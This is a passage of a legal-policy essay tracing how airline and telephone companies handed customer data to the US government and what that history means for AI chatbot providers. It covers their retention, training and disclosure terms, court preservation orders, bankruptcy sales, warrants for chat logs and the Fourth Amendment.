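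JetBlue had made a clear promise and its chief executive had admitted breaking it, but the passengers got nothing. After the ruling, a spokeswoman said the transfer had been "found to be lawful" but had violated the company's policy, according to Pinsent Masons' *JetBlue gets passenger privacy case thrown out*. That overstates Amon's decision. She did not approve the transfer, and she dismissed the contract claim because the passengers could not show a loss that contract law recognises.

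Her ruling follows ordinary contract principles, which aim to put people in the financial position they would have been in if the other side had kept the bargain. Those principles work for a late delivery of grain but do very little for a broken promise of confidentiality, because the person who received the promise usually wanted to avoid exposure, not a financial loss. A company can address this by promising a reasonable fixed payment for each breach, but a company that expects to need an exception has little reason to offer one.

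### The other routes for passengers

The passengers had tried to avoid the damages problem by suing under the Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The Act restricts what providers of communication or data-processing services to the public may disclose. JetBlue's passengers sought at least $1,000 each, which would have come to $1.5 billion for 1.5 million people. Amon and the judges in the Northwest cases all held that the Act did not apply. They reasoned that an airline with a website uses the internet to sell flights but does not provide the communication service itself.

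State consumer-protection law did not help customers either, because Amon held that the federal Airline Deregulation Act displaced it. That left the Department of Transportation as the main authority on whether an airline had deceived its customers. The TSA had been part of that department when it wrote to JetBlue, so the department now had to judge a practice in which its own agency had been involved.

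EPIC complained to the Department of Transportation about Northwest. The department's *Order Dismissing Complaint* (2004) gives three grounds for taking no action. First, Northwest had promised not to sell data, which did not clearly rule out giving it to the government. Second, a promise never to share data with the government would have been unenforceable, because the law requires airlines to produce such records on demand. Third, nobody had suffered measurable harm, since NASA had kept the discs in a locked cabinet in a locked office.

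The second ground is the weakest, because an airline can promise to refuse voluntary requests and still obey compulsory ones, and NASA had no power to compel Northwest to hand over anything. The department's finding on harm is stronger, at least for the NASA transfer. But it has the same result as Amon's ruling. If exposure to government researchers does not count as harm, a company can break its promise without consequence as long as the researchers are careful.

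JetBlue and the other defendants also argued that federal control of aviation security shielded them from state-law claims, since they had helped at a federal agency's request. Amon was sympathetic about their motives but rejected this argument for dismissing the case. She wrote that the TSA could presumably have required the passenger lists after the proper consultations, but had only asked, and JetBlue had "voluntarily complied". She refused to assume that Congress meant to excuse airlines from state law whenever they believed they were acting for national security.

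That distinction might have mattered a great deal to a passenger who could prove a financial loss, but it would not have lasted long. In November 2004 the TSA ordered airlines to supply passenger records for testing a new screening system. Voluntary sharing had already been extensive. CBS News reported an official finding that the TSA had a role in 14 transfers, involving at least 12 million records, between February 2002 and June 2003.

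### The telephone companies and the NSA

Telephone customers had much stronger legal protection than airline customers, because Congress had already forbidden the kind of help their companies allegedly gave. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without a court order when it suspected that one party had links to al-Qaeda. The agency also collected records of Americans' calls in bulk. The *New York Times* revealed the interception in December 2005, and *USA Today* reported on the call records in May 2006.

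The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required an order from a secret court for such interception inside the United States. The Stored Communications Act barred providers from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, except in listed circumstances such as emergencies. The judge in *Dyer* had ruled that this law did not cover an airline, but he wrote that it clearly covered telecommunications companies whose lines carry internet traffic. These laws also made it less difficult for customers to deal with the requirement to prove a loss. The federal wiretap law, for example, allows a court to award $10,000 for an illegal interception without evidence of financial damage.

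The Justice Department defended the interception in 2006 partly by citing a resolution that Congress had passed within days of the attacks. The resolution authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible and did not mention surveillance. Four years later the department refused to read section 215 of the PATRIOT Act as overriding census confidentiality, because Congress had not clearly said that it did. The contrast shows that the clear-statement presumption protects people only when government lawyers choose to apply it, or when a court has the chance to make them.

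*USA Today* reported that Qwest, a telephone company that served much of the western United States, refused to hand over its customers' call records. A lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process, learned that it had none and did not want to seek any, and concluded that the request would violate federal telecommunications law. A jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading in 2007, so his later claim that the government punished Qwest by withholding contracts calls for some caution. *USA Today* also qualified its report, saying it could not confirm that BellSouth and Verizon had contracted with the NSA to provide the records in bulk.

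If the account of Qwest is right, a large company could read the statutes, ask an obvious question and decline the NSA's request. The refusal protected the records of Qwest's own customers, but it did not stop the NSA from going to other companies. The public did not learn of the refusal for more than four years.

### Hepting v. AT&T

In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers. A retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described equipment in a San Francisco building that copied internet traffic and sent the copy to a secure room that he believed served the NSA. The government intervened and asked the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets.

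Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case that July. He had to assume that the customers' allegations were true, and if they were, he wrote, AT&T could not seriously claim that a reasonable company would have thought such a dragnet legal. Dozens of similar suits against AT&T, Verizon and others ended up in his court. The customers still had to prove their case, and the secrecy dispute was on appeal, but they had got past the stage at which the airline passengers lost.

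Congress then changed the law. In July 2008 it passed the FISA Amendments Act, and the new section 802 gave the companies a way out of the pending suits. The provision, *Procedures for implementing statutory defenses* in the U.S. Code (2018), opens with the override clause that Congress had used for the census in 1942, "Notwithstanding any other provision of law". No one could maintain a civil suit against a person for assisting an intelligence agency, and the court had to dismiss it "promptly", if the Attorney General certified that one of five conditions applied:

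- The company had acted under an order of the secret FISA court.
- It had received a written certification of the kind that existing law already recognised.
- It had acted under a directive that surveillance law authorised.
- It had helped with a counterterrorism programme that the President authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, after a written request indicating that the programme was lawful.
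- It had not provided the alleged assistance at all.

Congress wrote the fourth condition for the NSA programme, and its dates cover the period before the government brought the interception under the FISA court. The condition required an official to have told the company in writing that the President had authorised the programme and that it had been determined to be lawful, but it did not require the programme to have actually been lawful.

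The judge therefore had little to decide. Walker had to accept the Attorney General's certification if it was supported by "substantial evidence", a lenient standard that is met when a reasonable person could reach the same conclusion. He could look at the underlying letters and orders, but if the Attorney General said that disclosure would harm national security, he had to review them in private, without the customers' lawyers. In that case he also could not reveal which of the five conditions applied, so the public order could be the same whether a company had copied its customers' traffic or done nothing.

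A companion section stopped states from investigating or punishing the companies for helping. Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certifications in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the suits against the companies in June 2009.

### The appeal

The customers appealed on constitutional grounds. They argued that Congress had in effect let the Attorney General decide, suit by suit, whether the old law or the new immunity would apply, and that relying on evidence they could not see denied them a real hearing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the immunity in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011). It found no violation of the separation of powers or due process, holding that the Attorney General was applying a law Congress had written and that the courts still had a role in reviewing his decision. The Supreme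 Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

Another group of customers, led by Joe McMurray, argued that their legal claims were property, and that the government had taken them and owed compensation. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of that case for lack of jurisdiction, according to FindLaw's *In re NSA Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011), so it did not decide whether the customers were right. Their argument is generally difficult to make because courts often treat a lawsuit as secure property only after a final judgment, and Congress has wide room to change the rules before then.

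Congress lifted the census limit before the 1943 disclosure. The telephone companies, by contrast, allegedly disclosed customers' data while the ban was in force, and Congress removed the customers' remedy years later through the 2008 immunity. Because Congress left the ban itself in place, a customer reading the Stored Communications Act in 2009 would have found the same prohibition as in 2001 and no sign that the largest set of claims under it had just been eliminated.

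### Who should pay for a mistaken assurance

The companies and the government had a serious argument for immunity. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the letters the companies had received and reported in 2007 that every letter described the programme as authorised by the President. A company could not inspect the classified intelligence or call its own witnesses about the legal advice. The state-secrets privilege could also stop it from showing a court the letters that would have helped its defence. The committee feared that companies facing ruinous suits would hesitate to comply with lawful requests in the next emergency.

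Critics replied that the law already protected a company that acted properly. The wiretap statute barred suits if a company had a court order, or a written certification that no warrant was required and that all the statutory requirements had been met. Good-faith reliance was also a defence. Congress had written those conditions so that a company would insist on the proper documents before giving the government access to its network. If a vaguer letter could protect the company afterwards, it had much less reason to insist. Qwest, which had reportedly taken the legal risk seriously and refused, gained no advantage from its caution.

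The letters give some support to the critics. All but one stated that the Attorney General had determined the programme to be lawful. The exception, which covered less than 60 days, relied on the President's own counsel instead. Any company lawyer who noticed the change should have questioned it. The 2008 immunity did not require the Attorney General to have made the determination, so it could cover that letter too.

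The companies' good faith is most plausible in the first weeks after the attacks, when a company might reasonably have acted first and checked later. It is much less plausible for a programme that ran for more than five years, with regular letters and plenty of time to ask for a court order. Secrecy was a real problem throughout, but Congress could have dealt with it without sacrificing the customers' claims. Senator Arlen Specter proposed making the government the defendant in place of the companies, which would have protected them while still letting a court decide whether the surveillance was legal, but the Senate rejected his proposal.

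Supporters of immunity pointed out that customers could still sue the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency* describes the main attempt, which the appeals court revived on the same day in 2011 that it upheld the companies' immunity. Carolyn Jewel and other AT&T customers pursued the case for another decade. The courts ruled against them because they could not prove that the NSA had collected their own communications unless they used evidence the government was entitled to keep secret, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2022. In 2010 an Islamic charity in Oregon won damages from the government for illegal surveillance. The appeals court reversed the award two years later, holding that Congress had never agreed to let people sue the United States for damages under the part of FISA the charity had relied on.

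## What AI companies store and what they promise

The airlines and telephone companies mostly held records of what their customers did, such as the flights they took and the numbers they called. A company that runs a chatbot also stores what people write, often about their health, money or relationships, and it can usually connect those words to a name. Most of its promises about the data are in its own policies, which it can change.

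### What a provider holds

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists the data it collects in its *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September. An account record can include a person's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and purchases. OpenAI also stores prompts, uploaded files, images, audio, video and data from any outside services the user connects. It logs the device, the times of use and the internet address, which shows roughly where the user is. If someone connects their phone's address book, OpenAI uploads information from it, so it may hold details of people who have never used ChatGPT.

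Some chatbots also remember details from one conversation and use them in another. King, Klyman and colleagues found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that ChatGPT did this by default. Users delete memories separately from conversations, so a memory of someone's illness may remain after they delete the chat about it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added identity checks to its policy in July 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, Anthropic may collect an image of a user's government identity document, a photo or video of the user, and a template of their facial geometry. An account opened under an invented name would then reliably identify its user.

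Providers also create records when automated systems check conversations for misuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that the company keeps chats its systems flag as violations for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A score can therefore outlast the conversation by five years, when nobody could reread the chat to check whether the flag was correct. If the scores stay linked to accounts, staff could use them to list everyone flagged for a particular subject, much as census clerks could sort punched cards by race before pulling the forms.

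### Consumer and business terms

AI companies generally give businesses stronger promises than they give individuals. Many business customers reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. The table compares the main terms of five companies. It takes the Google and Meta consumer terms from King and colleagues, and the xAI terms from that company's privacy policy and developer documentation.

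| Company and date of terms | Training on consumers' chats | How long it keeps consumers' chats | Business terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No training by default; API logs for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training data | No training without permission; API data for up to 30 days |
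| Google, 2025 | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default; three years if a person has reviewed them | No training without permission on paid services |
| Meta, 2025 | Yes, with no clear way to opt out | As long as Meta needs them | No training on prompts sent through its Llama API |
| xAI, 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No training without permission; API data for up to 30 days |

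The deletion periods have exceptions for legal duties and for safety or abuse investigations. The opt-outs have exceptions too. At OpenAI, opting out protects only new conversations, and clicking thumbs up or thumbs down afterward may send the entire conversation for training. Anthropic still uses conversations that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has opted out.

King and colleagues at Stanford University made the most systematic comparison of these policies. They started with the main privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025, then followed the links in those policies and opened new accounts to collect whatever else a user would see. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand because they thought language models were too unreliable. Their categories came mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked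 each person's coding.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The companies' main policies often left out important practices, and the researchers had to read six documents to work out OpenAI's practices.

The study examined what companies disclosed, not what they did, and some of its findings are less firm than the headline suggests. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so its inclusion is based on a notice inside the chatbot. The study lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI in its summary table as keeping chats indefinitely, but finds in the text that all six companies appear to keep some chat data indefinitely. Both can be true if the table describes ordinary chats and the text includes those held for safety or quality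 checks.

The main finding still held for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI now also collects information about the advertising interests of users on its free and Go plans. ConductAtlas recorded another version of Anthropic's policy, effective 10 September 2026, which restructured the section on Korea.

### When business customers objected

The strongest promise available is zero data retention, under which a provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as "a clear promise". OpenAI offers it only to approved business customers, and still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them. OpenAI's developer terms also let it make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer after giving written notice.

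In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* began requiring customers with zero retention to accept 30 days' storage if they wanted its most capable models. Customers who stayed on earlier models could keep their existing terms. The company made the change because some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards, and this pattern is hard to detect when requests aren't stored.

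Many businesses refused to accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. In August, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to look for misuse across many requests while customers kept the data on their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's.

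By early September Anthropic had backed down. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers, and restored zero retention for eligible customers until the system was ready. Businesses got this reversal in less than three months because they could switch to a competitor and their contracts were valuable to Anthropic. The June rule did not affect consumers, since Anthropic already stored their conversations.

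### The clauses that limit the promise

Every provider has to allow for disclosures that the law requires, but current policies go well beyond that. OpenAI may share personal data with government authorities if it believes in good faith that the law requires it. It may also share data to detect or prevent illegal activity, to protect the safety of "the public", or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. These last three grounds do not require a government demand. The policy does require the sharing to comply with the law, so a statute that forbids a disclosure still applies.

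OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers look at conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, and that the company may refer a case to the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Most people would probably want it to do so. But the safety clause in its policy does not require the threat to be imminent, or even to concern a particular person, so OpenAI could adopt a much looser practice without changing the policy.

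Anthropic rewrote its disclosure clause in July 2026, and ConductAtlas shows the two versions side by side. The earlier version allowed disclosure to regulators "as required by law", including in response to their requests or to help with investigations, which left it unclear whether a request alone was enough. The new version refers to an "enforceable governmental request", which is narrower and better for users.

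The same revision also widened the clause. Anthropic may now share data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, or to "detect, prevent, or otherwise address" illegal activity. The earlier version mentioned health, safety and fraud, but not property or illegal activity in general, although it ended with a catch-all for anything the law permitted. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* described the revision as adding clarity about when the company may share data, and told users that "our commitments haven't" changed. That is fair for the three commitments it went on to list, which were about selling data, advertising and control over training, but harder to defend for disclosure.

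In the JetBlue case, the airline had plainly broken its promise. If OpenAI or Anthropic volunteered conversations after an attack, it could instead cite a clause about public safety or serious harm, and users would have to show that the company did not genuinely believe the clause applied or that a statute prohibited the disclosure.

Users' data may also pass to a different company. OpenAI's policy allows it to show personal data to a potential buyer's advisers and transfer the data to a successor "along with other assets", including in a bankruptcy. Anthropic's policy has a similar clause. Neither clause requires the new owner to keep the old policy.

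### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Companies also reserve the right to change their terms. In an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic promised that it would "not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models" unless its systems had flagged the conversation, the user had reported it, or the user had opted in. In the same document, Anthropic said it might update the policy and would notify users of material changes "as appropriate".

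In August 2025 Anthropic reversed its default and said it would train on conversations from free and individual paid accounts unless users opted out. It would keep that data for up to five years. Anthropic told users that the existing 30-day period would still apply if they declined. It first gave existing users until 28 September to decide, then extended the deadline to 8 October. Business and government customers kept their old terms.

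Anthropic described the new arrangement as applying to people who "choose to allow us" to use their data. In *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Field described it as training on everyone who did not opt out. The notice to existing users had a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch for training that was already on, so a user who pressed the button without reading further agreed to training. Field's description is therefore more informative, though Anthropic did ask every user, which is more than most companies do when they change a policy.

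Anthropic also applied its new terms only to new conversations and to old ones that the user resumed, so other chats finished under the earlier promise kept their protection. Congress set no such limit in 1942, when Section 1402 opened census records that the Commerce Department held "now or hereafter". If a user turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using their chats in later training, but it does not remove them from models it has already trained or from training under way.

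For a user worried about the government, the longer retention period matters more than the training. No later law can make the company hand over a conversation it deleted after 30days, but one it keeps for five years may still exist after two elections. Anthropic says it stores the training copies in de-identified form, which would make it harder to find a particular person's chats. That protection is weaker for conversations its systems flag. The company separates these from the user's identity to train its safety systems, but its policy lets it reconnect them to enforce its terms.

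### Deleted chats in a copyright lawsuit

EFF has warned that police and litigants will eventually seek any large store of user data. The largest known demand so far came from private litigants. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. They feared that people who had used the chatbot to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their conversations.

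On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI told users it was complying "because we must follow the law" while it challenged the demand, and said only a small legal and security team could access the data.

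A ChatGPT user who tried to join the case called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang refused to let him join and reasonably pointed out that a private company was holding the data for a limited purpose in a lawsuit. But the order also meant that millions of people were wrong to believe the conversations they had deleted would be gone within 30 days. The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's objection to the order in June.

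The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that Wang approved in October. OpenAI resumed its usual deletion practices, except for accounts connected to web domains the publishers had identified. The data it had already set aside stayed available for the case.

The second dispute was about handing over conversations. The *Times* originally wanted 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million held on consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI then argued that it should search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, since more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing information that identified users. She declined to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

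The judges thought users had enough protection from the sample's size, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see the logs. They also thought conversations without news content were relevant to OpenAI's own defence, because they could help show how people normally used ChatGPT. Those are good reasons in a copyright case, where the lawyers have no interest in who the users are. Removing identifying details would protect people much less if the recipient were looking for someone. King and colleagues warn that the context of a conversation can reveal who a person is even after a company strips out names and addresses.

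OpenAI did not break its promise in either dispute, because its policy allows it to keep and disclose data when the law requires it. At the request of private companies, a magistrate judge used ordinary rules of evidence to suspend the deletion of most users' chats for more than four months. This required no new law from Congress. Conversations that OpenAI had already erased by 13 May or had never stored were safe.

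### Character.AI's users as an asset

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Many of its users had treated the characters as friends or partners, and the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It could now sell its stored conversations to pay its creditors. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported the states' objection.

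In 2000 the online shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, sued. The case led Congress to add a rule to US bankruptcy law. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal information, the company can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with a court's approval after an independent ombudsman has reviewed the sale.

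The rule protects people whose company promised not to transfer their data, but it does little for those whose company's policy allows transfers in a sale, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do. A company can therefore avoid most of the rule by adding a sentence to its policy years before it gets into trouble.

In early December a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company told users in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that their data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. If the court approves, children will have some protection, but how the new owner uses the data adults gave Character.AI will depend largely on its own terms.

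### What regulators can do

The FTC can act against a company that breaks its privacy policy, because federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It can also object when a company quietly changes its policy and applies the new version to data already collected. In 2004 it brought such a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for renting out customers' details after promising not to. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that they could break the law in the same way. Anthropic's 2025 policy change would probably be acceptable by this standard, since the company notified users and did not apply the new policy to their finished chats.

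King and colleagues cite three cases in which the FTC ordered companies that had trained AI on personal data to delete the algorithms as well as the data. Such orders could deter a company more than the contract claims against JetBlue did, because the FTC does not have to show that any particular customer lost money. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Users cannot sue under the federal law themselves, so they depend on the FTC to act.

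State law adds some protection. California residents can ask a company what data it holds about them, have that data deleted and limit the use of sensitive information, and 19 other states had passed consumer privacy laws by the time of the Stanford study. State attorneys general can also sue over deceptive promises. The Airline Deregulation Act blocked the passengers' state consumer-protection claims against JetBlue, but it does not cover chatbot companies, so it would not block similar claims by their users.

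None of these laws would do much about data that a company had already given to the government, because they regulate businesses, not federal agencies. California's law expressly lets companies comply with subpoenas and cooperate with law enforcement. A company that shared data under one of its disclosure clauses would also have a good defense against a charge of deception, because it had told users that it might do so.

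If the company had no such excuse, the FTC would have to decide whether to punish it for helping another part of the federal government. The Department of Transportation faced a similar decision with Northwest and dismissed the complaint. The FTC could order the company to delete its own copy of the conversations but could not make the agency that received them delete its copy.

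## When the government needs a warrant for AI conversations

Investigators can take someone's chatbot conversations from the person's phone or computer, or demand them from the company that stores them. The Stored Communications Act and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, both limit demands on the company. Neither mentions AI, and courts have barely begun to apply them to chatbot conversations.

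### Contents and other records

The Act protects the contents of a communication more strongly than records about it, such as who sent it and when. Section 2702, as reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, bars the providers it covers from knowingly disclosing contents to anyone, with some exceptions. Section 2703 sets out what the government needs before it can force a provider to hand over data.

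| Data | Least the government needs under the Act |
|---|---|
| Basic account details, such as name, address, login times and means of payment | A subpoena |
| Other records that do not reveal contents | A court order |
| Contents in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less | A warrant |
| Older contents, and contents held by a remote computing service | A subpoena or court order with notice to the user, or a warrant without notice |

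A judge can issue a warrant only after finding probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what officers may search for. The government can get a court order under the Act with only specific facts suggesting that the data is relevant and material to a criminal investigation. Prosecutors and many agencies can get a subpoena without a judge's approval.

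The rule in the last row dates from 1986, when storage was expensive and a message left with a provider for six months looked abandoned. On some readings of the Act, the government also doesn't need a warrant for a message once its recipient has opened it. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, object that the Act therefore lets the government obtain "vast swaths of user content" without a warrant. They want Congress to require a warrant for all contents. Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado directed law enforcement and information security at Google for 13 years.

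Chatbot conversations would be poorly protected under the old rules, because users read the responses as soon as they appear and companies often keep them for much longer than six months.

### Whether a prompt is a communication

The Act covers electronic communication services, which let people send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. A sceptic could argue that a prompt has no "contents" in the legal sense, because someone typing to a machine is not communicating with anybody.

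Pell and Salgado reply that Congress defined an electronic communication broadly enough to include data that a person sends to a computer for processing, even if no other person receives it. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, based on a lecture she gave at Harvard in March 2026, Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Courts have disagreed more about which parts of these exchanges count as contents, but they have included search queries and the information people enter in online forms. She thinks a chatbot's response also counts as contents, because it conveys the substance of the exchange.

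This is a good argument, and it explains why JetBlue's passengers lost under the same Act while chatbot users might win. JetBlue used a website to sell flights, whereas a chatbot company sells the conversation itself. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a panel also thought many chatbots probably fit both of the Act's categories.

Training on consumers' chats may cause more difficulty, because the Act's rule for remote computing protects contents only if the provider holds them solely to store or process them for the customer and has no authority to access them for other services. A government lawyer could argue that training is another purpose. If a court agreed, consumers who had not opted out might lose a protection that business customers kept. No court appears to have decided this, or whether the Act covers AI companies at all.

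### The first known warrants

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known federal search warrant directed to OpenAI for a user's data. Department of Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator had described his use of ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the responses.

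The agents quoted this material in their warrant application. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, explains that they wanted OpenAI to find the account that produced it and supply the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and the government has since arrested a suspect. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the prompts seem unrelated to the alleged crimes. They were useful only because nobody else was likely to have typed them.

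The application cited the Stored Communications Act's provisions on contents and on other records. Pfefferkorn treats this as a sign that the government accepts that the Act applies to OpenAI, but she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an earlier application for emails.

In January 2026, the FBI used a more conventional warrant in a stalking case where it already had a suspect. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that the FBI obtained the man's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. He had allegedly used them to make about 200 pornographic videos of a woman resembling the wife of the man he was harassing. Court Watch says the warrant went to X, the social network, while Pfefferkorn says it went to xAI, which owned X. The warrant is sealed, so the public can't see which law the FBI relied on.

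Agents got a warrant both times, but OpenAI's rules would have left them little choice. OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2025) allows the company to disclose what users write only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. For other data, a subpoena or court order is also enough, and there is a separate exception for emergencies. The xAI policy that Pfefferkorn quotes is looser, requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". EFF has said that Anthropic could also be more precise about requiring a warrant.

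When Pfefferkorn wrote in October 2025, OpenAI's latest transparency report listed 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. That is very few for a service that then had some 800 million weekly users, but such requests can increase quickly. Google received its first warrant for data on phones near a crime scene in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The number of requests can also understate how many people they affect, because a single warrant can cover many accounts.

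The figures also leave out conversations that police find without asking a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism suspect who, according to police, gave them his passcode and let them search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

In another case, FBI agents searching a fraud defendant's home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with a chatbot about his defence. Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026) reports that Judge Jed Rakoff refused to treat them as privileged, even though the defendant had later sent them to his lawyers. Privilege protects some communications even from investigators with a warrant, and most private papers have never been privileged, so the ruling does not mean that the government can get chats from a company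 without a warrant.

### From bank records to phone records

The statute's gaps would matter less if the Fourth Amendment required a warrant. For decades the main obstacle was the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dialled. A chatbot user also gives information to a company, so on a strict reading of the doctrine the government would not need a warrant for any of it.

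A federal appeals court refused to extend this reasoning to email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). The government had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court held that he could reasonably expect the emails to stay private even though the provider could read them. It also held that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional so far as it let the government get them without a warrant. The decision binds courts in only four states, but large technology companies adopted it as their standard everywhere. The court warned, however, that a provider might defeat its users' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would inspect and monitor their email.

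The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police had conducted a search when they obtained at least seven days of records showing which mobile phone masts a suspect's phone had used. The Court reasoned that location records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and that people do not really "share" them, because a phone creates them whenever it is in use and modern life is hard to manage without a phone.

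### Chatrie v. United States

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union, then further movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

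In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices agreed that the police carried out a Fourth Amendment search when they got Chatrie's location data from Google. Three dissented. The government had argued that the police took too little data, only two hours' worth, for it to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much officers take.

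The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. It argued that even if people can't avoid carrying a phone, Google's Location History was an optional service that only about a third of account holders had turned on. Kagan replied that Google had pressed people to enable it, and that almost everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in. She wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She also compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them.

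Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on property rights. In its terms, Google called the data "your" information, let Chatrie edit, export or delete it, and promised to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Gorsuch thought this gave Chatrie enough of an owner's rights for the data to count as one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent treated Google like the bank in *Miller*. Chatrie had chosen to give Google his location, Google used it for its own business, and it had told users it might share the data with police. Alito also complained that the majority had left no clear boundary. Card payments reveal a great deal about a person and are hard to avoid, yet *Miller* still lets police get bank records without a warrant. He asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Google searches or Amazon purchases,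 which he thought the third-party doctrine plainly covered.

The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid and, if it wasn't, whether prosecutors could still use the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. It also left in place the exceptions that allow searches without a warrant in an emergency.

### How far the ruling reaches chat logs

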